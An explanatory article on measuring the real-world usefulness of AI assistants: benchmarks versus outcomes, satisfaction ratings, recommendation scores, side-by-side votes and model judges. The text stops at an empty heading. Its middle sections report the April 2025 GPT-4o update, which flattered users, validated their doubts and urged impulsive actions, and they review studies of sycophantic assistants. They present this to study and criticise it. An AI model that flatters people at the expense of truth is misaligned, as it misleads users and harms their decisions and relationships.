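# Measuring how useful AI assistants are to the people who use them

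## What usefulness means and how it differs from capability

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks requested in ordinary language. A company builds it around a model, the trained system that produces the answers. Developers mostly compare models by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Benchmarks measure capability, which is what a model can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone benefits. People who buy, deploy or regulate an assistant usually care more about its usefulness, meaning how much better people achieve their goals with the assistant than without it.

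That definition involves comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the assistant or with a different one. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, because a person who spent Tuesday working with an assistant did not also spend it working without one. Researchers have to estimate it, for instance by comparing two similar groups. This is laborious, so most people who judge an assistant rely on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what they care about. The number of conversations is a proxy for benefit, and a medical exam score is a proxy for good medical advice, though either may be a poor one.

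### From capability to value

A capable model benefits its users only if several conditions all hold. People must use it for the task, and they must finish the task. The work must take less time or turn out better than it would have without the model. That gain must then lead to an outcome, meaning a change in the user's life or work such as recovery, learning or profit, and the outcome must be worth something to the user.

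Preparing a US income tax return is an example. The IRS estimates that people who file Form 1040, the main individual return, spend an average of 12 hours and $290 out of pocket, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Individual Income Tax Compliance Burdens Ease for the New Filing Season*.

How well a model scores on tax returns depends on whether one counts correct cells or fully correct returns. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) tested models on returns that accountants had written. OpenAI's GPT-6, working alone, filled in 83% of the cells correctly but completed only 38% of the returns without an error. One wrong cell makes a return wrong, and a single cell can depend on a chain of thirty steps. With web search, the share of perfect returns rose to 66%. It reached 100% when GPT-6 wrote a tax program and repaired it against a separate set of worked examples.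 The model was the same each time, so a filer's chance of a correct return depended heavily on the tools and procedure used with it.

An assistant can't help a tax filer who never opens it, and it may not help one who does. The IRS counted 25 million sessions with its chatbots and voice bots in one filing season, The Washington Times (2026) reported, yet IRS surveys found that 80% of taxpayers considered the chatbots unhelpful, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. At least some of these bots give preprogrammed answers, so the figures aren't evidence about language models, but they do show that a large number of sessions doesn't mean users found an assistant helpful.

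It can be hard to tell whether people finished what they came to do. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) audited the text chats in which human IRS staff help people who owe tax. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) counted 46% of about 636,000 chats in 2023 and 2024 as resolved. In the rest, the taxpayer gave up waiting, the chat disconnected, or staff told the taxpayer to phone. But "resolved" also covered people staff had referred to another IRS office, some of whom presumably left without an answer. These numbers are also questionable, because IRS reports showed one employee handling 603 chats at once in a system that allows three.

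Completing a tax return with an AI assistant may take as long as it did without one, because the filer still has to gather documents, check the assistant's figures and fix its mistakes. Schwartz and Waters (2026) point out in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that even correct output can need so much checking that a tool that saves time in theory becomes a burden. The IRS had stated that live chat saved time for taxpayers and employees, but the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) concluded that the agency could not substantiate this because it had never analysed how the chats performed.

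A tax filer wants to pay the right amount of tax and hear no more about it, so time saved does not measure the outcome. The IRS measure of burden counts hours and out-of-pocket costs but leaves out the tax itself and any losses from poor choices of deductions or credits (Federal Register, 2024). An assistant that cut the job from twelve hours to two but missed a $600 credit would look like a pure gain on that measure.

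An AI assistant's usefulness for preparing tax returns depends on what filers would have done without it. Ordinary tax software already computes returns by fixed rules, so a person who would have used it has little accuracy to gain. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 filers have access to an assistant, 40 use it and file whatever it produces, and 66% of those returns are right. That makes about 26 correct returns. If half of the 40 would have filed correctly anyway, the assistant has added only about 6. At 38% accuracy, there would be about 5 fewer correct returns than if nobody had used it, so a capable model can have negative usefulness.

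### Why test scores stop short

The tax returns in Han and colleagues' test come from *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a benchmark that gives the model all the information it needs. *TaxCalcBench* describes tax filing as an exercise in collecting personal financial data. The benchmark therefore leaves out much of the filer's work, as well as checking, signing and filing the return.

In *The Second Half* (2025), the researcher Shunyu Yao wrote that models had surpassed most people on the bar exam and won gold medals at international olympiads, yet the world had not changed much, at least judged by economics and GDP. He called this the utility problem and suggested that its root was a set of habits in test design. Tests usually give the model a task, let it work alone and score the result automatically, whereas real users talk to an assistant throughout, and it has to ask for facts they did not think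 to mention. Tests also treat tasks as independent and average the results, so the model meets each problem afresh, whereas a software engineer gets better at fixing a body of code as she comes to know it. A tax assistant faces both difficulties, since it must ask about a second job the user did not mention and would do better next year if it remembered this year's return.

Yao proposed building tests that drop these assumptions, and he pointed to some that already involve real or simulated users. His diagnosis is plausible, but GDP is weak evidence for it, because GDP would have lagged even with perfect tests if firms had been slow to adopt the tools.

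Studies of people using the systems give more direct evidence. In one experiment on medical advice, people working with a model did worse than the model did alone. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of trials in software engineering and medicine, found that benefits often fell short of what people expected before deployment. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports that models with similar capability scores can affect people differently, and that tests of single responses miss patterns that build up over a conversation, such as repeated encouragement of dependence.

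### Judging what happens to people

If outputs are the wrong thing to grade, the alternative is to grade what happens to the user. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define utility as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal through using an AI system:

U = C_after − C_before

C is a list of measurements of the person, such as the quality of their decisions or how much they remember. It is called "capability", but it belongs to the person and not to the model. If the baseline, C_before, measures the same person working unaided at the same moment, U captures immediate help. If it measures the person before they ever used the system, U can capture lasting change, provided the later test is also unaided. A student may gain on the first and lose on the second, writing better essays with the assistant in March but worse ones without it in June.

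They give U a separate value for each kind of user because an average can hide losses. In their invented example, a company considers a coding assistant that passes 89% of its tests and speeds up work by 32%. U is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review.

Mondal and Bhardwaj base their argument on 28 cases, which they sort by what went wrong. In some cases the proxy was bad. One health algorithm used cost as a proxy for need, and Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same risk scores. In other cases the measurement came too early. Therapy chatbots reduced symptoms within weeks, but the evidence of benefit at longer follow-up is weak. Averages also hid differences. Personalised learning systems raised overall scores, but weaker students gained less.

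The cases show that a system can score well and still produce poor results, but not how often this happens. The two researchers picked cases that had gone badly, so they did not count the systems that scored well and then helped. Several cases, including a sepsis alarm and a score for predicting reoffending, do not involve generative AI. Others lack the comparison that the definition of utility requires. In one study they cite, about 40% of the completions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, contained a known type of security flaw, but that figure means little for usefulness without the rate for programmers working unaided.

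### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still needed. They are cheap to run, anyone can repeat them, and they are available before release, when a model has no users to study. By the time a year-long field study reports its results, the model's maker may have replaced it. Some decisions can't be studied with field experiments at all. ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained* contrasts coding, where experiments are easy, with deciding whether to invade a country. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ara Khan said that two models with the same score can behave quite differently in use, but that giving up on measurement creates the opposite problem.

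Mondal and Bhardwaj accept much of this. They regard benchmark performance as "necessary but not sufficient" evidence for any system whose use has serious consequences. The tax results fit that view. Qwen 3.6 8B, a small open model, produced no fully correct return even when it could repair its program, so it can be ruled out for the job without a field study. A high score, though, would not be enough to show that a model is suited to the job. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose simulated users to make the fuller measurement affordable. They concede that a simulator may share the blind spots of the system under test, so they would first calibrate it against data from real deployments.

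### Goodhart's law

Any proxy becomes less trustworthy once people have a reason to raise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. A proxy works because the things that normally raise it also raise the real goal, but under pressure people find ways to raise the proxy alone. If the IRS paid its chat staff by the share of chats marked resolved, they could raise that share by referring more taxpayers to other offices, and fewer people would get answers. Model developers have the same incentive with benchmarks, and scores can also rise because test questions have leaked into the training data.

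### Converting time saved into speed

People easily confuse two measures of how much AI speeds up work. The time saving is the share of task time that AI removes, and the speed factor is how many times as fast the work goes. If s is the saving, the speed factor is 1 / (1 − s), so savings of 50%, 80% and 90% mean working 2, 5 and 10 times as fast. On a 12-hour tax return, raising the saving from 80% to 90% doubles the speed factor but saves only another 1.2 hours.

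The speed factor for a whole job shrinks quickly when AI speeds up only part of it. Suppose a tax return takes 12 hours, 4 of them spent filling in forms, and an assistant removes 80% of the form-filling time, or 3.2 hours. The filer then spends an hour checking the result. The net saving is 2.2 hours, or 18% of the job, so the whole job goes about 1.2 times as fast even though the form-filling goes 5 times as fast. Averaging speed factors across tasks is also misleading. If one hour-long task goes 2 times as fast and another 10 times, the average factor is 6, but the two together take 36 minutes instead of 120, which is 3.3 times as fast. Nor does working 5 times as fast mean producing 5 times the value, since a person who owes one tax return has no use for five.

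Someone judging an assistant therefore has to decide which question they are asking before choosing a measure.

| Question | Kind of measure | For the tax return |
|---|---|---|
| Were users pleased? | Ratings, surveys and what users do next | Filers' ratings, and whether they come back next year |
| Did they finish the task? | Task success rate: the share of attempts that meet a stated quality bar | Share of attempts that end in a correct, filed return |
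| Did they save time? | Randomised trial, which assigns people or tasks by chance to work with or without AI; estimates from logs and surveys | Hours from first document to filing, checking included |
| Did life or work improve? | Outcomes, against a comparison group | Tax overpaid, credits missed, penalties |
| Was it the model? | Comparison that changes the model and keeps the product and users the same | Error rates in the same tax software with a different model |

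## Asking users whether they were helped

The cheapest way to find out whether an assistant helped someone is to ask them. Companies mostly use five measures, which differ in the question users answer and in how the score is calculated.

| Instrument | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Good or bad answer? | Ups ÷ (ups + downs) |
| Satisfaction score | How satisfied are you overall? Five points, from extremely dissatisfied to extremely satisfied | The mean, or the share choosing the top two points |
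| Recommendation score (Net Promoter Score) | How likely are you to recommend it, from 0 to 10? | Percentage answering 9 or 10, minus percentage answering 0 to 6 |
| System Usability Scale | Do you agree with these ten statements about ease of use, half of them favourable and half unfavourable? Five points each | Each answer earns 0 to 4 points, 4 being the most favourable; the total times 2.5 gives 0 to 100 |
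| Side-by-side vote | Which of these two answers is better? | A rating for each model, fitted to its wins and losses |

None of the five questions covers what would have happened without the assistant. A filer who is satisfied with a tax assistant may be comparing it with last year's software, with what the advertising promised, or with nothing in particular. Only the side-by-side vote specifies a comparison, and that comparison is between two assistants.

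### Thumbs up or down

Rating a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes one click, but few people do it because it doesn't help them finish their task. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 65 thumbs-down in a sample of 40,000 conversations (0.16%) from a Chinese AI assistant, whose logs they used to build the benchmark *UXBench*. Users repeated or reworded a question more than 200 times as often as they gave a thumbs-down, which is one reason companies also infer satisfaction from behaviour.

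Rarity would do little harm if the people who rate were typical. They often aren't, and the resulting selection effect, known as response bias, can be large. Suppose that satisfied users always press thumbs-up when they rate, and dissatisfied users thumbs-down. If s is the share of satisfied users, a the share of them who rate, and b the share of dissatisfied users who rate, then

thumbs-up rate = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

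Annoyed users are more likely to respond than contented ones, so let b be 4% and a be 1%. The table shows the result for 1,000 chats, first with 80% of users satisfied, then after two different changes to the product.

| | Satisfied | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Ups | Downs | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 1% | 4% | 8 | 8 | 50% |
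| Warmer tone | 80% | 2% | 4% | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| Better answers | 90% | 1% | 4% | 9 | 4 | 69% |

The warmer tone made satisfied users more likely to leave a rating without satisfying anyone new, yet the dashboard shows almost as much improvement as it would if the number of dissatisfied users had halved. An A/B test, which compares the two versions on randomly chosen groups of users, does not remove this problem. The groups start out alike, but the tone then changes which users leave ratings.

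At the start, 16 of the 1,000 chats received a rating and 8 of those were positive, so without assumptions about the other 984, the number of satisfied users could be anywhere from 8 to 992. Asking a random sample of users, and following up to get as many replies as possible, narrows this range. If 60% reply and 80% of those are satisfied, then between 48% and 88% of the sample are satisfied, which is still a wide range but requires no assumptions about who chooses to reply.

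A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also doesn't record why the user gave it. Verbosity was the most common failure that Hong and colleagues catalogued, so a correct answer can get a thumbs-down for being too long. A wrong answer can get a thumbs-up because the user doesn't yet know it is wrong. For example, someone who receives a neat but mistaken tax return may not learn of the mistake until the tax office writes to them.

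### Satisfaction scores

A survey can reach people who never click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and it can ask users of several products the same question. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of seven chat platforms in late 2025. They collected 388 responses, but their satisfaction figures come from a second wave of 237, collected after they added DeepSeek and Mistral to the checklist. On a five-point scale, Claude averaged 3.80, ChatGPT 3.78 and DeepSeek 3.78, and the differences among the three were not statistically significant.

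Only 45 people rated Claude and 40 rated DeepSeek, compared with 139 for ChatGPT, so the survey doesn't show that the three are equally good. A rough calculation from the reported spreads suggests that either Claude or ChatGPT could be a third of a point ahead of the other without the survey detecting it.

Assistants with equal average ratings can also differ in how widely those ratings are spread. The survey includes a net satisfaction score, the percentage of users who are extremely satisfied minus the percentage who are dissatisfied to any degree. ChatGPT scored +8.6 with 27.3% extremely satisfied, so 18.7% of its raters must have been dissatisfied. DeepSeek scored +12.5 with 17.5% extremely satisfied, which leaves 5% dissatisfied, or two people. ChatGPT had larger shares of both groups, which offset each other in the average.

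Who answers affects survey results as much as it affects thumbs ratings. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and 79.5% of their respondents used AI chat daily. People rated only the platforms they had used in the past six months, so those who had given up on a platform earlier were left out, which is a form of survivorship bias. Ratings also varied with personal history. Respondents whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while those who came to it from another tool rated it 2.82. That 1.34-point gap is wider than the gap between the best and worst platforms in the survey. Habit might explain it, or people who came to ChatGPT from another tool may have been looking for something it lacked.

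Different surveys therefore put the same products in different orders, so a vendor can probably find one that ranks its product first. Gemini came fourth in Awan and colleagues' survey. It came first in *AI Platforms* (2026) from the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), with 76 out of 100 against 73 for both Claude and ChatGPT. That index drew on 2,711 US adults, according to Constellation Research's *AI platform ACSI scores lag airlines, social media and mortgage brokers* (2026). The polling firm YouGov, which included former users, put Claude first with a net score of 56.2 and Gemini at 46.5, according to TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*.

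### Usability and recommendation scores

The System Usability Scale dates from 1986 and works for any product with an interface, so an assistant's score can be compared with those of banking websites and office software. The average score across more than 500 products is 68. *The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software (2025)*, by Lewis and Sauro, reports a survey of 153 US users conducted in early 2025 for the research firm MeasuringU. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all scored at least in the mid-70s, with no significant differences between them.

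The scale's ten statements concern the interface, and a chat box is a very simple interface. A tax assistant that was easy to use but got the tax wrong would still score well. Lewis and Sauro also used a two-statement questionnaire that separates ease ("This product is easy to use") from usefulness ("This product's features meet my needs"). For all three products, users rated ease significantly higher than usefulness. They also found that Claude's users were more tech-savvy than ChatGPT's, reporting an average of 7.0 activities on a ten-item technical checklist against 4.7, so differences between the products' scores may reflect differences between their users.

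MeasuringU repeated the exercise in May 2026 with 420 US users and added Grok. Ray and Scott reported in *You Finally Have a Yardstick for AI Chat* that the four products again scored close together, within 3.1 points on the usability scale and 5.5 points on ease and usefulness combined, and that neither spread was statistically significant. Recommendation scores diverged, with Claude falling from 43 in 2025 to 28 in 2026 and ChatGPT falling from 39 to 7.

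Those numbers need some caution because the recommendation score discards most of the detail in users' answers. A user's answer can rise from 0 to 6 without affecting the score, but a rise from 6 to 7 increases it because the user no longer counts as a detractor. The score is also noisy because it subtracts one percentage from another. If the 420 users split evenly among the products and about 60% of them counted as promoters or detractors, chance alone could produce a gap of about 20 points between two products, so the 21-point gap between Claude and ChatGPT is barely large enough for the study to detect. The question also doesn't measure benefit directly, since a person may rely on an assistant for help with debt or an illness and recommend it to nobody.

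The fall from 2025 is harder to attribute to chance, and scores fell for every product that MeasuringU covered in both years, even though the models had improved. The newer sample may have included more casual or reluctant users, or people may have come to expect more.

### Delight and the Kano model

Product researchers have a standard way to account for rising expectations. In 1984 the Japanese quality researcher Noriaki Kano and his colleagues argued that satisfaction and dissatisfaction are not opposite ends of one scale. Some features please people but aren't missed when absent, while others are taken for granted but anger people when absent. To tell them apart, researchers using Kano's method ask people how they would feel if the product had a feature and how they would feel if it did not. People answer each question with "I like it", "I expect it", "I am neutral", "I can tolerate it"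 or "I dislike it", and the pair of answers determines the feature's category.

| With the feature | Without it: like | Without it: expect | Without it: neutral | Without it: tolerate | Without it: dislike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Like** | Questionable | Delight | Delight | Delight | Performance |
| **Expect** | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
| **Neutral** | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
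| **Tolerate** | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
| **Dislike** | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse | Questionable |

A performance feature pleases people in proportion to how well it works. "Reverse" means the person would rather not have the feature, and "questionable" means the two answers contradict each other.

Take a tax assistant that remembers last year's return. A filer who would like this, and could tolerate its absence, counts under delight. One who expects it and would dislike its absence counts under must-be, and one who dislikes the idea of stored tax records and would like their absence counts under reverse. Suppose 100 filers answer when the feature is new, and another 100 two years later:

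| | Delight | Performance | Must-be | Indifferent | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | 45 | 15 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Two years later | 15 | 30 | 35 | 15 | 5 |

Analysts usually leave out the reverse answers and condense such counts into two shares. The first is the share of people whom the feature can please (delight plus performance), which falls here from 60 to 45 of 95. The second is the share whom its absence would annoy (performance plus must-be), which rises from 20 to 65 of 95. The feature is equally useful throughout, sparing each filer the same hour of retyping, but a satisfaction survey would show a substantial benefit in the first year and little by the third.

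The drift in this invented example is typical. Kano later illustrated it with the television remote control, which Japanese buyers found delightful in the early 1980s and took for granted by the late 1990s. Assistants may be making the same shift faster. Morning Consult, a polling company, found that people's emotional connection to ChatGPT fell from 4.06 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale in four months, although ChatGPT was still the AI brand that came to mind first.

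Users' delight is a poor guide to an assistant's value. A playful feature can raise ratings without saving anyone time, and people may not mention the feature they rely on most until it breaks. Economists get a better measure of this reliance by asking people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up the product.

### Side-by-side votes

Asking people to compare two answers removes some of this drift, because both answers face the same expectations on the same day. The best-known example is LMArena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site reveals the names afterwards. A statistical model then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, so that for models with ratings R₁ and R₂

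chance that model 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points wins 64% of the decided votes between them, and one that leads by 20 points wins about 53%. Most voters could therefore hardly tell apart models separated by small gaps near the top of the table.

The ratings only compare models with each other. When voters compare two wrong tax returns, one still wins, and if every model improved equally, no rating would change. Voters rarely check facts before they choose, which favours answers that read well. The set-up also differs from ordinary use, in which, as Hong and colleagues point out, people see one response at a time. Awan and colleagues add that a vote on one short exchange leaves out price, interface and reliability over months.

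A ranking also depends on who votes and what criteria they use. Prolific, a British company that recruits people for research, built its own ranking, Humaine, because it thought existing ones tested the wrong things. ChatGPT came eighth in Humaine, lower than it usually places in independent rankings, according to BGR's *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT, According To Users*.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

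Developers use ratings to train models as well as to judge them, so flawed ratings can also change how a model behaves. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If people give higher scores to answers that please them, the model can drift towards sycophancy, which means pleasing users at the expense of what is true or good for them.

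On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

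OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before launch. The model did well in offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions before release, but none of the offline tests used to decide launches measured sycophancy. It also did well in A/B tests, where the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The A/B tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so OpenAI was checking the model partly with the same kind of signal that had helped make it sycophantic. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and launched it.

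The company reversed course within days. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem in early use, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat faults of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, give more weight to hands-on testing and offer an optional early trial phase. These later measures seem better aimed, because long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval. How much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed to the problem remains uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment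 and published no experiment that removed that signal but kept the other changes.

### Whether people prefer sycophantic answers

Later experiments have separated approval from benefit more clearly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled assistants. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and offered several perspectives, and one challenged the user. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to cite objective advice.

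People also rate sycophantic answers more highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. Those who received endorsement rated the responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. It is not clear that this harmed them, because the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. In a companion experiment, 804 people read about invented disputes in which outside judges had already found the protagonist in the wrong, and endorsement reduced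 willingness to make amends by 28%.

Users' preference for sycophantic assistants does not seem to fade with time. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and their colleagues found that users of a sycophantic assistant kept rating their conversations as more helpful than users of a neutral one did, and felt increasingly understood by it. They also became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. A company that gave weight to long-term satisfaction with its product, as OpenAI proposed, would have judged the sycophantic assistant a success.

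Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether the assistant people like better also helps them more with their work. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no extra instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the unmodified model 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. The accuracy-first version got an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified model, and people also trusted it less.

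In a separate experiment, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had drafted. Their writing improved by similar amounts with every version, and final quality did not detectably differ. The large differences in approval therefore came with almost no difference in results, at least on an easy task graded by a model judge.

Two features of the design limit what this shows. The policy questions had no correct answers, so participants were not knowingly choosing falsehood over truth. The instructions also changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its independence. Tone and accuracy may be hard to separate anyway, since Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. More reassuringly, neither sycophantic version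 earned higher ratings than the unmodified model, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on a test where 50% would be neutral. Flattery beyond that level may gain a company nothing.

### Remedies

Telling a model to value accuracy reduces sycophancy, as Naveed and Fain's benchmark results show, but it also lowers user satisfaction, by about 0.64 points after statistical adjustment. That drop is roughly twice the gap between the first and fifth platforms in Awan and colleagues' survey. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but a company that ranked releases by satisfaction could easily reject the more accurate one.

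Legislators have considered warning users instead. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a sycophantic assistant under a randomly assigned banner. A notice that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A warning that it might validate users even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, their view of its objectivity and their wish to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warning did not reliably change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The experiment can't rule out very small benefits, but it shows that trust ratings can fall while the assistant's influence stays about the same.

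The researchers suggest changing the model's behaviour, for instance by having it ask questions that help users reason, or present several perspectives before validating users. They did not test either idea. However, one of the three assistants in the 500-person choice experiment was neutral and offered several perspectives, and most participants preferred the assistant that agreed with them.

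## Reading satisfaction from what users do

Few users rate an assistant's answers, but logs record what every user does next. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied 372 developers who used Cider Chat, a coding assistant at Google, over nine weeks. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down in only 2% of about 6,300 conversations. In about 67%, they sent another message after an answer, and the researchers could look for pleasure or annoyance in its wording.

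Wording is one of several behavioural signals, and most of them have more than one explanation.

| What the user did | Usual reading | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or reworded the question | The answer missed the point | The user has a second, similar case |
| Regenerated the answer | The first answer was poor | The user wants several drafts to choose from |
| Copied the answer | It was good enough to use | The user is pasting it elsewhere to check it |
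| Edited the answer | It needed repair | It was close enough to be worth repairing |
| Left without replying | The user gave up | The user had what they came for |
| Thanked the assistant | It helped | The user is polite, or hasn't found the mistake yet |
| Came back next week | It is worth using | Last week's answer did not solve the problem |

The timing of a user's next message is no clearer a sign of satisfaction. Hong and colleagues count a user as skimming if the next message arrives within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the answer. They set these thresholds using cases where a user skimmed and then clicked dislike. But a tax filer who finds the standard deduction in the first line of the answer will also reply quickly.

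In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much users' behaviour fails to show about their reactions. They asked 1,058 people to do two tasks of their own choosing with one of 20 models and to note privately what they thought of the answers as they went. The notes contained 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, but the messages to the assistant revealed only 450. Whatever they thought of an answer, people usually built on their previous request in their next message.

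That is a problem for scoring guides that treat continuing the conversation as approval. The five-point guide in *BoRP* (2026), for instance, gives a logical follow-up question 4 points, one fewer than strong praise. Language models also had trouble inferring the private reactions from the transcripts. In a test of three leading models by Jin and colleagues, the guesses averaged 2.54 out of 5 for similarity to the real reactions. Writing notes may have made the participants more critical than usual, so the gap between private reactions and what the transcripts show may be smaller in ordinary use.

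### Session length

A 12-turn chat may come from a user working through a hard problem, or from one who asks the same question five ways and gives up. The tianpan.co blog post *AI Product Metrics Nobody Uses* therefore recommends first splitting sessions by whether the user's problem was solved, then looking at their length. Suppose the average session with a tax assistant grows from 6 turns to 7. The table shows two ways this could happen across 1,000 sessions.

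| | Solved sessions | Average turns | Unsolved sessions | Average turns | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 800 | 5 | 200 | 10 | 6 |
| Filers bring harder questions | 800 | 6.25 | 200 | 10 | 7 |
| Answers get worse | 600 | 5 | 400 | 10 | 7 |

The overall average is the same in both cases, although 200 more filers left without a solution in the second. A product that files tax returns can record which sessions ended in a filed return, but in open-ended chat someone has to judge success from the transcript.

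### How a model judge labels a conversation

No company can have people read millions of transcripts, so many use a model judge, a language model told to grade them. Lin and colleagues introduced one widely used four-step method, SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics), in 2024. Microsoft researchers have used it to study conversations with the company's assistant.

1. Researchers collect conversations that already carry a label, such as a thumbs-up, and a language model writes down why each user seemed satisfied or dissatisfied.
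2. The model condenses these reasons into two rubrics, or lists of criteria, one for satisfaction and one for dissatisfaction.
3. The judge reads a new conversation and checks it against both rubrics.
4. Researchers subtract the dissatisfaction score from the satisfaction score, which gives a result between −100 and 100, as *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) describes.

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) uses a SPUR-style prompt that requires the judge to list the criteria that matched and give a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a one-sentence reason, so a person can see why a conversation got its label. If someone filing taxes writes "no, I'm self-employed" and later "great, that worked", the judge should match a correction on the dissatisfaction rubric and praise on the satisfaction rubric.

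Researchers then check the judge on conversations whose labels it has not seen. For *WildFeedback* (2024), four expert annotators labelled 50 conversations containing over 500 messages and settled their disagreements by discussion. GPT-4 spotted signs of satisfaction with 91.7% accuracy. About 73% of the signs it reported were real (precision), and it found about 73% of the real ones (recall). Its accuracy was high partly because such signs were rare. The three figures together imply that only about 15% of the messages contained one, so a judge that never reported any would have been right about 85% of the time.

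### The ChatGPT classifier

The largest published use of a satisfaction judge is in a paper from OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million consumer conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed personal details, and no person read the messages. GPT-5 was then given each message with up to ten earlier messages and the next two, and labelled the interaction good, bad or unknown according to whether the user's next message expressed satisfaction.

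Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. Part of the rise could come from changes in what people used ChatGPT for. Technical help, which had a low ratio of 2.7 good interactions to 1 bad, shrank from 12% of use to about 5%, which would raise the overall ratio even if no answer improved. But multimedia requests, such as making images, had an even lower ratio of 1.7 and grew from 2% to 7% of use, which would lower it.

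Comparing topics is even riskier, because people who are chatting tend to put their feelings into words, whereas a programmer may just paste in the next error message. This may partly explain why self-expression, which covers small talk, personal reflection and role play, had a ratio above 7.

OpenAI did not publish the prompt for this classifier. Its researchers checked the labels against human judgements of public conversations and against users' thumbs ratings. Thoughtful Technologist's blog post *How People Use ChatGPT*, which has the same title as the paper, points out that the human check used only 149 conversations and that the labellers hardly agreed with each other (their kappa was 0.13). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If two readers each labelled 80% of conversations good, they would agree on 68% by chance and on about 72%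 with a kappa of 0.13. When people can't agree on the label, the classifier's agreement with any one of them is weak evidence that it is accurate. The upward trend is more trustworthy than the level, provided the classifier's errors stayed about the same over the year.

### UXBench

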